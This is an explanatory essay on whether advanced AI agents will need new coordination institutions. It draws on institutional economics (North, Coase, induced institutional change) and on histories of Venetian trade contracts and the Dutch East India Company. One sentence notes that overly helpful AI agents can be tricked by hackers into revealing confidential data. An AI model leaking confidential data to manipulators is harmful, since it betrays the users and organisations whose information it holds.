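# Forecasting which coordination institutions advanced AI will require or displace

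## What is a coordination institution, and when does a technology need a new one?

A coordination institution is a lasting set of rules, usually with an organisation that runs it, that lets many parties trade, pool money or settle obligations without negotiating everything afresh. Banks, stock exchanges, clearing houses and joint-stock companies are the standard examples. Some people who write about advanced AI forecast new institutions for AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act for someone, for example by searching, negotiating or paying. Others forecast that agents will make existing firms and middlemen redundant. Both groups argue from economic history that trade, steam and railways required new institutions, and that AI should follow the same course. How far history supports this argument depends partly on definitions, because people use "institution", "require" and "displace"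 to mean several different things.

### Rules and players

Economists usually start from the economic historian Douglass North's definition of institutions. In *Economic Performance through Time*, North (1993) called them "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". He included laws and constitutions, norms and conventions, and the ways people enforce them. He distinguished institutions from organisations, which are groups with a common purpose, such as firms, trade unions and universities. Company law is an institution in this sense, and a railway company is an organisation that operates under it.

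Kingston and Caballero (2008), in *Comparing Theories of Institutional Change*, describe North's definition as the most commonly cited one, but they find no consensus on how to think about institutions. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, prefers "systems of established and prevalent social rules", which includes language, money, table manners and firms. He argues that firms count because no organisation can function without rules about who belongs to it and who is in charge. North and Hodgson disagree less than it seems, because North accepted in letters to Hodgson in 2002 that organisations have their own internal players and rules, and explained that he treats them as single players only when he analyses a whole economy.

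For forecasting, the broader view, which counts both rules and the organizations that run them, is more useful. A stock exchange is both a rulebook and the body that runs it, so someone who predicts that AI agents will need an exchange is predicting both. The term "coordination institution" still excludes language, table manners and ordinary firms that just make things, but it includes the legal form of the company, which many firms share.

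### Transaction costs

The usual explanation of why such rules matter comes from Ronald Coase, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1991. In *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled being puzzled as a student that businesses employ managers to coordinate work when, according to his teacher, prices coordinate the economy. By the summer of 1932 he had concluded that businesses do this because using the market has costs. People have to discover prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect what they are buying and settle disputes. Economists now call these transaction costs.

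Suppose Ana would sell her used car for anything above £3,000 and Ben would pay up to £3,400, so a sale would leave them £400 better off between them. But they have to find each other, Ben wants a mechanic to look at the car, and both want some assurance that the money and the papers will change hands. If all this costs £500, no sale takes place. A marketplace with standard inspections and a payment guarantee might cut the cost to £150, and then the sale goes ahead and leaves them £250 better off.

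The same comparison of costs explains why firms exist. A delivery business that needs a driver every day puts one on the payroll because negotiating a new deal each morning would cost more. Coase argued that a firm survives only while it coordinates more cheaply than the market or another firm would. So a technology that makes searching, bargaining or checking cheaper can shift work between firms and markets in either direction. North cites his estimate with John Wallis that transacting accounted for 45 percent of US national product in 1970.

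### Function and form

An institution's function is the problem it solves, and its form is the arrangement that solves it. Merton and Bodie (2004) build a theory of finance on this distinction in *The Design of Financial Systems*. They hold functions fixed and let forms vary, so a private business, a government or a family may supply the same function. Econlib (2008) lists six financial functions: making payments, pooling money for large investments, moving resources across time and space, managing risk, providing information, and handling the conflicts that arise when one person acts for another.

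Merton and Bodie give an example of how a forecaster can correctly predict the function that will be needed but not the form it will take. If American savers irrationally refused to buy foreign shares, one might predict a boom in funds that specialise in foreign investment. But American manufacturers could raise money cheaply at home and build plants abroad, and their shareholders would own foreign assets without any new kind of fund. The manufacturers would be a functional substitute, an older or improvised arrangement that does the job a new institution was expected to do.

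A **bank** takes in money that depositors can withdraw at short notice and lends it for months or years. Its functions are to pool small savings into larger loans, judge which borrowers will repay, and move payments between accounts. Its form is usually a licensed company, often with a state guarantee behind its deposits. Relatives who lend to one another and merchants who give customers credit perform some of the same functions.

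An **exchange** brings together buyers and sellers of the same thing, so that traders quickly find a counterparty and everyone can see the price. Exchanges have ranged from members' clubs with trading floors to companies that run matching software. Coase pointed out that exchanges, which economists often use as examples of nearly perfect competition, heavily regulate their traders. An exchange sets what its members may trade, when they may trade it, and on what terms they settle, and these rules amount to a private law. Shopkeepers and wholesalers are scattered and have divergent interests, so they would find it hard to set up such a law and rely on the state's instead.

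A **clearing house** nets out what its members owe one another, so that each settles one balance. Suppose bank A owes B £100, B owes C £90, and C owes A £80. Without netting, the banks would have to move £270 in total, but with it A pays in £20 and B and C each receive £10. No pair of banks could have done this alone, because in each pair only one bank owes the other. A clearing house's function is to settle debts cheaply and safely, while its form may be an association of banks or a specialised company, generally with rules about what happens when a member cannot pay.

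A **joint-stock company** divides its capital into shares that owners can sell without ending the business. Its function is to pool money for projects too large or too risky for a few people, such as a railway or a mine, and to let investors leave without withdrawing capital from the project. Its form combines tradable shares with, in the modern version, a separate legal identity. Pagano (2026), in *The corporation from the Middle Ages to intellectual monopoly capitalism*, describes the business corporation as a "semi-person" that owns property and signs contracts in its own name, but that other people can buy and sell. Partnerships, bank loans and state funding can also pool capital, though each has drawbacks.

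### "Require" and "displace"

Saying that a technology requires an institution may mean that the technology cannot spread without it, that the technology will spread but work badly or do damage until the institution arrives, or only that the institution helps. An online shop, for example, cannot sell to strangers without some way of taking payment. It can sell without a system for handling disputes, but with more fraud and fewer customers. Customer ratings are useful, but the shop could operate without them.

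These claims need different evidence. One clear case of a technology spreading without the institution refutes the strict version. Testing the "works badly" version requires comparing places or periods that had the institution with ones that did not. The "helps" version is nearly impossible to refute, so a forecast based on it is not very informative. It also matters whether the technology requires a function or a particular form of institution. The shop strictly needs payment, but not card payment, since cash on delivery would do. Coase made a strict claim about the ex-communist countries in 1991, when he said that no significant market economy was possible there "without the appropriate institutions", but the word "appropriate" does not specify what form those institutions must take.

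"Displace" is just as loose. Sometimes the form disappears. Sometimes it loses share: travel agents still exist, though airlines and websites now sell many of the tickets they used to sell. And sometimes the form survives with its function gone. The East India Company had lost its trading monopolies by the 1830s and its government of India in 1858, but it did not dissolve until 1874. Someone who counted surviving organisations in 1870 would have marked it as not displaced. It is better to follow the function and ask which arrangement now does the work, whatever has happened to the name. (Politics, not a new technology, finished off the East India Company, so a displacement that comes after an invention need not be its result.)

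### The claim about AI

*Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* opens by stating that "every technological revolution depends on new economic mechanisms" as much as on technical ones. It was published by the AI Disclosures Project, which the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly runs with the economist Ilan Strauss. By mechanisms, the project means the rules and incentives that determine who gets paid, who gets credit and who can take part. It adds that many of these are still missing for AI.

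The claim that technological revolutions come with new economic mechanisms is testable only if "mechanism" means something separate from the technology, such as a market, a registry or a body that certifies quality. O'Reilly's essay on the subject also includes packet switching (cutting data into small pieces that travel separately), the web, Google's search ranking and its advertising auction, several of which are pieces of engineering. If a technology's own technical rules count as mechanisms, every technological revolution has new ones more or less by definition. O'Reilly does propose mechanisms for AI agents that are separate from the technology.

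A second version, backed by a 23-member coalition, appeared in the magazine *Noema* in the summer of 2026. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White compare the adaptation that AI requires with the institutional changes that accompanied industrialisation, electrification and the rise of the internet. They write that each of these took decades of deliberate investment in organisations, skills, law and civic life. Citing the economist Carlota Perez, they call such investments "prerequisites" for a technology's success.

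That is the strict sense of "require", but Weyl and colleagues do not keep to it. Elsewhere they write that an AI system will "underdeliver on its potential" or cause harm in an unprepared society, which is the "works badly" sense, and that technological change "succeeds best" alongside institutional imagination, which is closer to "helps". Their five historical cases are the American reforms of the Progressive Era, the Bretton Woods monetary system, the ARPANET (the internet's forerunner), India's digital identity and payment system, and Taiwan's digital democracy. None of them is electrification, and Bretton Woods was a response to depression and war more than to any invention. The main problem is that they chose these cases as successful adjustments. They mention "smart cities" as a vision that mostly disappointed, but a list of successes cannot show how often the needed institution fails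 to appear, or how often a technology manages without it.

### Four steps that can fail separately

A forecast that AI will need some institution combines four claims: a problem will arise, solving it will require a certain function, a particular form will supply that function, and it will do so by some date. Suppose a forecaster gives the problem a 90 percent chance, the function 80 percent if the problem arises, the form 40 percent if the function is right, and the date 30 percent if the form is right. The whole forecast then has just under a 9 percent chance of being correct, even though the first two claims are likely. People who argue for a new institution tend to focus on showing that the problem will arise, which is usually the easiest claim to establish.

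The problem may never arise, or may go away without help. Weyl and colleagues worry that today's agents are too eager to help, so hackers can trick them into revealing confidential data. This is a real weakness, but part of it is specific to current models, and better training might reduce it before anyone builds an institution to address it.

A forecaster can identify a real problem but mistake the function an institution must perform to solve it. Merton and Bodie explain that if depositors expect a bank run, each of them does best to withdraw first, even from a bank they all know to be solvent, and the withdrawals then bring it down. A guarantee of deposits can stop this, but better information about the bank's loans would not. A forecaster who assumed that depositors only needed to know which banks were sound could therefore miss the need for a guarantee.

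Historical analogies seem weakest for predicting the form an institution will take. *Alexander Gerschenkron* (Fishlow, 2003) reviews an economic historian's work on how European countries industrialised. Gerschenkron found that latecomers used substitutes for the accumulated capital that others, treating England's path as normal, had considered a precondition. In Germany large banks supplied the capital, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state took a bigger and more direct part. This counts against inferring one required form from one successful country. It does not show that a country can always find a substitute, because, as Fishlow notes, the theory largely leaves out failures.

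An existing institution, such as the ordinary corporation, may also be enough to solve a serious coordination problem that a new technology creates. Pagano describes how American cars became heavier and less stable when carmakers moved from open to closed bodies, so body and engine needed a joint design that no contract could specify in advance. On his account, General Motors therefore took over its body maker, Fisher Body, and settled design disputes inside one company.

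Current proposals for AI often identify a function and go straight to one institution to perform it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) starts from a sensible function, identifying who is responsible when an AI causes harm. It notes that the corporation once solved a similar problem for sprawling enterprises, and concludes that law needs an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Yet *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists other ways to perform this function, including a rule that every agent that makes contracts must have a registered human or company behind it. O'Reilly and Strauss are more careful. In their preface to Rodriguez (2026), they predict that the layers agent markets need "will be built" but leave open whether these will be public infrastructure or private chokepoints.

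Finally, the right form of institution may come late or not at all. North argued that people with bargaining power usually write the formal rules to suit themselves, and that most societies in history got "stuck" with institutions that never led to the impersonal trade that makes countries rich. Merton and Bodie are more optimistic. They expect new institutions to develop where the old ones leave large inefficiencies, though their examples come from modern finance, where entry is easy and the profits from fixing a problem are obvious. On timing, Weyl and colleagues speak of decades, while O'Reilly writes only that we will "eventually" need institutions to maintain standards. An estimate in decades needs a starting point, because an invention may wait many years for its first customer. Institutional lag can be measured from a technology's first commercial use to the wide availability of an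 institution suited to it.

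## Why would a new technology lead people to build new institutions?

Economists usually answer that a new technology creates profits that nobody can collect under the existing arrangements, so somebody changes the arrangements. According to this theory of induced institutional change, people build new institutions when technology or prices make the gains from doing so exceed the costs. Stated so generally, the theory is close to a truism. Whether it can support a forecast depends on whose gains and costs count, and economists have disagreed about that for more than fifty years.

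### Profits that existing arrangements cannot capture

Lance Davis and Douglass North gave the theory its classic form in *Institutional Change and American Economic Growth* (1970), an article in which they tried to explain 175 years of American institutions by the search for profit. It condensed their book of the same title, published in 1971. They hold a country's ground rules fixed, such as those on voting, property and contract, and ask when people will set up a new arrangement within them, such as a company, a cooperative or a government programme.

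Their account starts with a shock to a settled economy, which may be a new technology, a change in prices or a change in the law. The shock makes possible a profit that people cannot get by carrying on as before. The obstacle may be that large-scale production is cheaper but needs more money than any one person has, that the benefits spill over to people who do not pay for them, that the venture is too risky for one person, or that transaction costs are too high. A group notices the profit and compares acting individually, forming a voluntary association and using the power of government. It chooses the option with the highest expected income after costs, giving less weight to income in later years.

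The business corporation is one example. A single owner who borrows to build a very large mill is a poor risk, because if he dies the lender may be left with specialised machinery that nobody wants to buy. A corporation outlives its owners, and limited liability caps what each investor can lose, so its founders can raise the money and earn profits from large-scale production that were out of reach before.

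Davis and North also count profits that come from taking income from other people. They mention the Mafia, which gained income by monopolising the trade in some illegal drugs, though it relied on coercive power that few others have. So under their theory, a new institution may help only its founders.

New arrangements appear some time after they would first be profitable. The 1971 book divides this delay into four parts: the time a group needs to perceive the profit and organise, to invent an arrangement if no suitable one exists, to choose among the options, and to start up. The sociologist William Ogburn had earlier called such delays "cultural lag". *Libros (clásicos): Institutional Change and American Economic Growth* (2013), a review of the book, explains that government arrangements take longest because they need political organisation first. The division is useful even without numbers.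 If promoters can copy an existing legal form, invention takes almost no time, while a long list of plausible options may make choosing take longer.

Davis and North hoped that a modified version of the model might predict future institutions, but they admitted that "it predicts relatively little" and was in places "woefully weak". They could say what kind of shock would lead people to look for a new arrangement, but not much about which one would result or when.

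### Demand and supply

The model concentrates on why people want new institutions. Demand alone could not explain what happened in agriculture, where new technology had clearly raised the gains from reform in many countries but reform had often not followed. *Toward a Theory of Induced Institutional Innovation* (Ruttan and Hayami, 1984) therefore explains institutional change through both demand and supply. New technology, scarcer resources and growing markets raise demand for new institutions. Politics, culture and knowledge of the social sciences determine how hard they are to supply.

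In nineteenth-century Thailand, trade with Europe and cheaper shipping raised the demand for rice, and land that had been abundant became scarce. Rights over people, in the form of slavery and forced labour, gave way to private land titles.

Their most detailed evidence comes from a rice-growing village in the Philippines that Yujiro Hayami and Masao Kikuchi studied. Between 1956 and 1976, irrigation and high-yielding varieties raised the village's annual rice output from 2.5 to 6.7 tonnes per hectare. Harvest workers customarily received a sixth of the crop. After yields rose, that share was worth 504 to 549 pesos per hectare, while the harvesting labour was worth only about 370 at market wages. By 1976, 83 percent of farmers had kept the sixth but reserved the harvest for workers who had first weeded the fields without pay. Weeding and harvesting together were worth 516 to 537 pesos, close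 to the value of the share.

Something similar happened to land. A land reform had let tenants pay a fixed rent based on past yields, and as yields rose the tenants kept a surplus of about 14 percent of the crop. Some began to sublet their plots, though the reform prohibited it. The number of sublet plots rose from one in 1956 to five in 1966 and 16 in 1976, and the subtenants paid so much rent that they had no surplus left.

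This is good evidence for the theory because the researchers compared the new contracts with market prices instead of assuming the contracts were worthwhile because they existed. But it comes from a single village of fewer than 500 people, and technology was not the only cause. The number of landless households rose from 20 to 54 between 1966 and 1976, which lowered the value of labour, and the surplus that made subletting attractive came partly from the reform. The new arrangements were also private contracts that needed no political campaign. Ruttan and Hayami note that change came much more slowly where it required one, as with the enclosure of English farmland.

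On the supply side, they point to Japanese villages, where families had long maintained roads and ditches together. This made modern farming cooperatives easier to organise than in South Asian villages, where caste divisions discouraged cooperation. Social science can also make institutional change easier. Research showing that poor farmers respond to prices led several governments to drop policies that assumed they did not.

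Politics can make new institutions too difficult to build for decades. Argentina's grain yields were slightly higher than those of the United States in the mid-1920s, but then stagnated until the mid-1970s. Ruttan and Hayami attribute this partly to the collapse of export markets in the 1930s and 1940s, and partly to a landed aristocracy whose dominance delayed institutions, such as agricultural research, that would have raised yields.

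### The condition for an institution to form

Ruttan and Hayami propose that political entrepreneurs will supply a new institution if their own expected return exceeds what it costs them to design it and to settle or suppress the conflicts it causes. In symbols, an institution forms if

*sG* > *C* + *L*

where *G* is the total gain, *s* is the share of it that the organisers can capture, *C* is the cost of organising, and *L* is the cost of overcoming those who lose. The return need not be money, since politicians may be paid in prestige and support.

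Suppose refrigerated lorries let 200 farms sell cheese in a distant city, but buyers there cannot tell good cheese from bad. A board that inspected and stamped the cheese would be worth £10 million over its life, £6 million to the buyers and £4 million to the farms. Five large farms consider founding it. Their share of the gain would be £800,000, and organising the board would cost them £500,000. The dealers who currently vouch for cheese would lose £2 million and lobby against the stamp, and defeating them would cost the five farms another £600,000. The five farms would spend £1.1 million to gain £800,000, so they do nothing, and everyone together forgoes £6.9 million, net of the dealers' losses and the founders' costs.

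The other 195 farms could solve this by contributing, since £1.1 million is only 27.5 percent of the farms' combined gain. But each farm would benefit from the stamp whether or not it paid. Lin (1989), in *An Economic Theory of Institutional Change*, argues that this problem is general. Because a new arrangement becomes a public good once someone introduces it, he argues, voluntary action will supply fewer new institutions than would be best for society.

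Small changes in the numbers reverse the outcome, even when the technology and the problem stay the same. If the founders could charge a fee that raised their share of the total gain from 8 to 12 percent, they would collect £1.2 million and the board would form. If instead the total gain grew by 10 percent a year while the costs stayed the same, the condition would hold after four years. If the gain grew by 5 percent a year and the dealers cost £1.5 million to defeat, it would take 19 years.

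Harmful institutions can also meet the condition, because it depends only on the organisers' own return. If the five farms could use the board to shut smaller rivals out of the city, they might gain enough to found the board even though everyone else lost more.

The share of the gain that organisers can keep also helps to explain why institutions with the same function take different forms. Ruttan and Hayami describe how companies paid for research on farm machinery, which patents protected, and on hybrid maize, whose parent lines they could keep secret. Growers' associations often funded research on plantation crops such as sugar and rubber, because the growers kept much of the benefit. Nobody could charge for better farming practices or for seed that farmers could save and replant, so public experiment stations did most of the research on these. This explanation was made after the fact,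 but a forecaster could ask in advance who will be able to collect the gain.

### Losers who block change

If a new institution creates £10 million of gains and £2 million of losses, the winners should be able to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Kingston and Caballero review two authors who explain why this often fails. One of them, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, argued that powerful groups may block a beneficial change if the winners cannot commit to compensating them. The payments would stretch over years, and often no outside authority can enforce a promise to make them. The cheese dealers, for instance, would have to trust a board that would no longer need their consent once it existed.

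The economist Gary Libecap, who studied how property rights arise, argued that existing rules create groups with an interest in keeping them, and often determine how much power those groups have to resist change. People who want change then settle for small adjustments, which are easier to agree on. In Ostrom's scheme, the outcome also depends on whose consent the higher-level rules require, which may be that of one dictator or a majority of voters. Two countries with the same technology and the same potential gain may therefore end up with different institutions, or one may build none.

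These arguments fit within the formation condition because they explain why *L* can be large. They also make the condition harder to use. A forecaster can use prices and quantities to estimate a gain, but the cost of defeating opponents depends on lobbying and coalitions that may not exist yet.

### North's change of mind

Olmstead and Goldberg (1975) criticized the theory in a paper that reused Davis and North's title, *Institutional Change and American Economic Growth*. North's own change of mind is better known, and Hodgson (2016) traces it book by book in *Introduction to the Douglass C. North Memorial Issue*. In 1971 and 1973 North assumed that new institutions were relatively efficient and appeared when their benefits exceeded their costs. In 1981 he still wrote that competition "dictates that the more efficient institution" will survive, but he immediately added that inefficient political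 structures can last a long time, because he could not otherwise explain why so many countries stayed poor under bad institutions. By 1990 he no longer assumed that competition weeds out inefficient institutions, even in competitive markets.

North's reasons concern what people know as well as what they want. Entrepreneurs who try to change the rules have incomplete information and mistaken ideas of how the economy works, and the feedback they get is often too weak to correct them. In his 1993 lecture, North argued that political bargains are particularly bad at correcting mistakes because politicians exchange promises for votes, the promises are hard to enforce, and a single voter has little reason to become informed. A group may therefore miss a profitable institution, or build one that does not work and keep it.

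The economist Philip Mirowski raised a different problem in 1981, which Hodgson also describes. North had suggested that the United States chose some political regulation over unregulated markets because regulation cost less. Mirowski asked where anyone could buy "more or less market organization", and Hodgson adds that North did not specify who was comparing the costs, or how. Without those answers, the theory can become circular. If an institution appears, the gains must have exceeded the costs, and if it does not, the costs must have been higher than they looked. Unlike most claims about future institutions, the Philippine study avoids this because it measured the gains separately.

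Some of North's own early evidence also pointed to the opposite effect, of institutions on technology. In a Dutch maritime museum in the 1960s, he noticed that model ships from successive periods showed no great technical advance but carried fewer and fewer guns. He concluded that the decline of piracy explained much of the growth in shipping productivity, along with larger markets that shortened time in port and filled ships in both directions. The Dutch fluyt, a cheap cargo ship with a small crew, had existed since the sixteenth century, but merchants could not use it widely on the oceans until the seas were safe enough to sail without guns and men to defend it.

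### Path dependence

North came to rely on path dependence, the idea that early events, including accidental ones, can permanently limit where a process ends up. The economic historian Paul David made the fullest argument for applying it to institutions. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994), he objected that Davis and North had treated institutions as plastic, as if people could reshape them whenever it was worthwhile. He gave three reasons why institutions are not plastic.

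- **Shared expectations.** Many rules work only because everyone expects everyone else to follow them, such as driving on a particular side of the road. Any choice would do, but once people have one it is costly for anybody to depart from it alone.
- **Codes.** Organisations develop their own ways of recording and passing on information. Learning them is an investment that people cannot recover, so an organisation changes them slowly even after their original purpose has gone.
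- **Interlocking parts.** An organisation that recruits by family will find it hard to promote by merit. Changing one rule disturbs the others, so people adapt new rules to fit the old ones.

David's example is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Unlike other countries' central banks, it has twelve regional banks, which reflects the influence of the national banks and clearing-house associations that shaped the 1913 law creating it. A forecaster could not have deduced this structure from the country's need for a central bank alone, but might have come closer by looking at who already ran its banking system.

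He compared institutions to the panda's thumb, an enlarged wrist bone that serves as a thumb because the panda had no spare finger to adapt. The Philippine harvest contract is somewhat similar. Farmers could have cut workers' customary share of the harvest from a sixth to an eighth, but they kept the sixth and changed what workers did to earn it.

David notes that path dependence may also lead people to subsidise the first users of a rule, as companies do with a technical standard, because they expect to profit once others have adopted it. The arrangement that becomes standard may then be worse than others that were available at the start. He accepts that a whole cluster of institutions sometimes collapses and people replace it, but his theory does not predict when.

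### Designed and evolved institutions

In Davis and North's account, promoters design an arrangement to make a profit, while the conventions David describes may arise without anyone designing them. Kingston and Caballero sort theories of institutional change by this difference. In theories of design, a ruler, a manager or a legislature makes the rules, and interest groups fight over them. In theories of evolution, many arrangements compete, people copy the successful ones, and the rest die out. The two processes often mix, since people may design each variant while nobody plans which one will spread.

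Institutions do not necessarily evolve towards the arrangement that is best for society. Some legal scholars argued that judge-made law tends towards efficiency, because people challenge wasteful rulings more often until judges overturn them. David replied that a party expecting many similar lawsuits has more reason to spend heavily on winning the first. The precedent may then favour whoever planned furthest ahead.

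Ruttan (2005), in *Social Science Knowledge and Induced Institutional Innovation*, accepts parts of both views. He treats the Philippine contracts as spontaneous in the sense used by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who doubted that people can alter institutions at will, but he also thinks social scientists can help design better institutions. North leaned towards design. In a handbook chapter, North (2005) called institutional change "a deliberate process", though one shaped by people's perceptions, accurate or not.

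Lin distinguishes induced change, which a group makes voluntarily in response to a profit, from imposed change, which a government makes by decree. Governments can supply institutions that free riding would otherwise prevent, such as the cheese board. But Lin argues that a state will act only if the benefits to the state exceed its costs, and that it may also fail because of ideology, conflicts between interest groups or a poor understanding of the problem. A government therefore would not necessarily create the cheese board, even if the group would benefit from it.

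The distinction mostly affects what a forecaster watches and how they date an institution's arrival. A designed institution leaves drafts, sponsors and votes, and usually has an opening day. The arrival date of an evolved one depends on the threshold chosen. Subletting in the Philippine village could count as arriving in 1956, when one plot was sublet, in 1976, when 16 were, or not at all, since most plots were never sublet. The forecaster has to fix the threshold in advance, because otherwise almost any date could be counted as correct.

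### What the theories let a forecaster predict

The theories differ in which part of a forecast they help with.

| Theory | Function | Form | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and North | Yes, if the uncaptured profit is visible | Only roughly: individual, voluntary or governmental | Only that government arrangements take longer |
| Ruttan and Hayami | Yes | Partly, from who can collect the gain | No, though dominant losers suggest a long delay |
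| Libecap and Ostrom | No | Often a small change to existing rules | No, though they help to predict a blockage |
| David | No | Partly, from the institutions already in place | No |
| North after 1990 | No | No | No |

Davis and North would probably have expected a new institution's function to be the easiest part to predict, and the table supports this. The best guess for its form seems to be a modified version of whatever already does a similar job, run by whoever can collect enough of the gain to make the effort worthwhile. That is vague, but it does count against predictions of an entirely new kind of body where an existing one could be adapted.

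North's row looks worse than it should. In his 2005 book *Understanding the Process of Economic Change*, North asked whether economists could build a theory of change as elegant as their theory of market equilibrium. He answered "probably not", but thought "somewhat more limited hypotheses" were possible. His later work still gives reason to lower the probability of any forecast that assumes people will recognise a profitable institution and build it correctly.

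None of the theories predicts how many years a new institution will take to form. The formation condition could in principle, but modest changes to two numbers in the cheese example moved the result from four years to 19, and nobody knows those numbers beforehand. A forecaster who needs a date has to estimate it from measured delays in past cases, then adjust for visible obstacles, such as an organised group that stands to lose from the new institution.

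## Did technology create the first banks, exchanges and joint-stock companies?

Technology did not create the first banks, exchanges or joint-stock companies. Merchants and governments built them between the eleventh and seventeenth centuries, mostly to finance distant trade, pay for wars or cope with unreliable coins. Ocean-going ships come closest to being a cause, because no company could have traded between Amsterdam and Java without them. But the Portuguese, Dutch and English sailed the same route to Asia and organised the trade in quite different ways.

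### The Venetian trading partnership

A medieval Venetian who wanted to trade with Constantinople needed more money than most people had. He could not easily borrow it, because he took the goods a lender might have claimed as security to sea with him. Merchants usually solved this by forming a partnership for a single voyage, called the colleganza in Venice and the commenda elsewhere. One partner stayed at home and put up the money, while the other travelled, traded and returned to divide the profit.

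Puga and Trefler (2013), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, translate a contract of August 1199 in which Giovanni Agadi gave Zaccaria Stagnario 300 pounds of Venetian pennies to trade with in Constantinople. Stagnario promised to hand over the capital and three quarters of any profit within 30 days of returning to Venice. If he had turned the 300 pounds into 500, Agadi would have received 450 and Stagnario, who had put in no money, would have received 50. If the ship had sunk, Agadi would have lost his 300 pounds and Stagnario would have owed nothing. But if Stagnario broke the agreement, he owed double the capital and profit, plus 20 percent interest a year, out of his own land and houses.

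Paying the man abroad a share of the profit suited a business in which he made all the decisions and nobody at home could watch him. It also let poor men into the trade. Stagnario's grandfather was a freed Croatian slave, but by 1207 Stagnario was a councillor to the governor of the Venetians in Constantinople and was financing other men's voyages.

Puga and Trefler attribute the spread of such contracts to the growth of trade, and the events that expanded Venice's trade were military and diplomatic. Byzantium retook Crete and Cyprus in the 960s, which reopened the eastern Mediterranean to Christian ships. In 1082 the Byzantine emperor, who needed Venice's navy against the Normans, gave Venetian merchants duty-free access to 23 ports. Over the next two centuries Venice also acquired deposit banks, bankruptcy laws and markets in debt. Davis and North's theory covers this case because it does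 not require the shock to be a new technology. However, the evidence is mostly about timing, and the earliest contracts that Puga and Trefler collected date from 1073, before the emperor's concession.

The Venetians may not have invented the commenda. In *Going the Distance* (2020), the legal historian Ron Harris compares how merchants across Europe and Asia organised long-distance trade, and argues that the commenda began in Arabia and spread to western Europe and China, whereas the business corporation stayed European until the colonial period. If he is right, Venetians wanted such a contract because of trade, but its form came from contact with Muslim merchants.

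### How the new rich closed Venice's institutions

Trade also changed who held power. Venice's ruler, the doge, had often passed his office to a relative, but from 1032 he could no longer appoint his successor. In 1172 a mob killed a doge whose fleet had failed against Byzantium, and the leading merchant families set up a parliament, the Great Council. Puga and Trefler compiled 8,178 names from its surviving membership lists for 1261 to 1296 and found that of the 162 families with seats in the early 1260s, 47 had none by the mid-1290s. By then, 50 new families, most of them engaged in long-distance trade, held 13 percent of the seats.

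The established families then stopped this. A vote in 1297 made it easy for men who had recently sat in the Council to return and hard for others to enter. The Council responded to a failed armed revolt in 1310 by creating the Council of Ten, which grew into a secret police. The Council had also bought off potential opponents by admitting many more families. By 1323, it had more than doubled in size, and only men whose fathers and grandfathers had been members could join.

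Council members then used their political power to control trade. A law of 1324 barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which excluded the poor. During the 1320s the state also took over organising the galley convoys, which carried the most valuable cargoes, and let only nobles bid to operate them. Puga and Trefler classify merchants as commoners if their families never sat in the Council between 1261 and 1323. Commoners took part in 51 percent of the surviving colleganza contracts from 1241 to 1261 and in 27 percent of those from 1310 to 1323. Only one of the 34 surviving contracts from 1324 to 1342 involved a commoner.

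The drop is large, but 34 contracts is a small sample, and none survive from 1262 to 1309. Puga and Trefler also set their formal model's parameters to suit Venice, so the model shows that their explanation is coherent but doesn't test it on another city. Still, the Venetian case is evidence against assuming that an institution lasts as long as the need for it. Long-distance trade still needed finance after 1324, but noble families increasingly supplied it through relatives and marriage alliances. Poorer merchants lost the way into trade that had made Stagnario rich.

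### How the Dutch East India Company became permanent

For centuries, it remained normal for a business to close when its voyage ended. Some companies raised a joint stock well before 1602, including England's Russia Company, chartered in 1555, but they did not steadily replace the older forms. Rossi, in *Companies and Company Law in England, 16th to 19th Centuries*, notes that the Russia and Levant companies later changed from joint-stock companies into regulated ones, whose members traded with their own money under common rules.

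Dutch merchants began sending fleets to Asia in 1595, and over seven years separate ventures from three cities sent 80 ships. Most made good profits, so investors readily put their money into the next voyage. But rivalry between the cities weakened the Dutch against Spain, Portugal and England, and the States General, the republic's federal assembly, pressed the ventures to merge. In March 1602 it chartered the Dutch East India Company (VOC). The charter gave the company a monopoly for 21 years but promised shareholders that it would wind up its accounts and return their capital after ten.

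Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2012), in *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation*, used the VOC's records to work out why it broke that promise. Shareholders had put up 6.4 million guilders in four instalments, and the founders expected sales from the first fleet to pay for later ones. But ships came home late because the directors used many of them to fight Spain and Portugal in Asia, and the average tour of duty grew to more than 1,200 days. Unsold spices from earlier companies still filled Dutch warehouses, so the VOC could not sell much of its own. In 1608 and 1609 it could send only three small ships.

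Cornelis Matelieff, who had commanded one of the fleets, explained in a series of memos that the promised end date made things worse. The company needed a permanent base in Asia, but current shareholders had no reason to pay for forts that would be useful only after 1612. Future investors would not join a successor company if the first one had failed to establish itself. He recommended ignoring the liquidation. Isaac le Maire, a former director, protested that this would be illegal and unfair to shareholders.

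The directors of the Dutch East India Company tried to placate shareholders with dividends worth 162.5 percent of their capital, offered largely in spices because the company lacked cash. Most shareholders refused the spices and had to wait years for their money. In July 1612 the States General let the company skip the promised liquidation. The company thus acquired permanent capital by breaking its contract with investors. They could now get their money out only by selling their shares. According to Gelderblom and colleagues, the company also lost the chance to sell new shares, because investors would now have demanded firm guarantees.

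Limited liability for directors took even longer. Shareholders could lose only what they had put in, but the directors pledged their own property when they borrowed for the company. In 1611 the province of Zeeland threatened the local directors with prison over unpaid import duties. In 1613, as a substitute for limited liability, shareholders agreed to cover the shortfall if a fleet earned less than 3.2 million guilders, in return for a 5 percent premium. The fleet apparently did earn less, but the company did not claim, probably because it still owed the same shareholders their dividends. In 1617 the directors agreed to guarantee the company's debts jointly, which by 1623 exceeded 8 million guilders, enough to bankrupt them all. That October the Amsterdam directors declared that people who signed the company's bonds were not personally liable for them.

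Gelderblom and colleagues conclude that the features of the modern corporation were added one at a time to fix a badly designed financing plan. This casts doubt on the common view that merchants designed the corporation to meet the demands of trade with Asia. But the two explanations differ less than Gelderblom and colleagues suggest, because long voyages and the cost of holding a position in Asia caused the shortage of money that the fixes addressed, even if nobody planned the solution.

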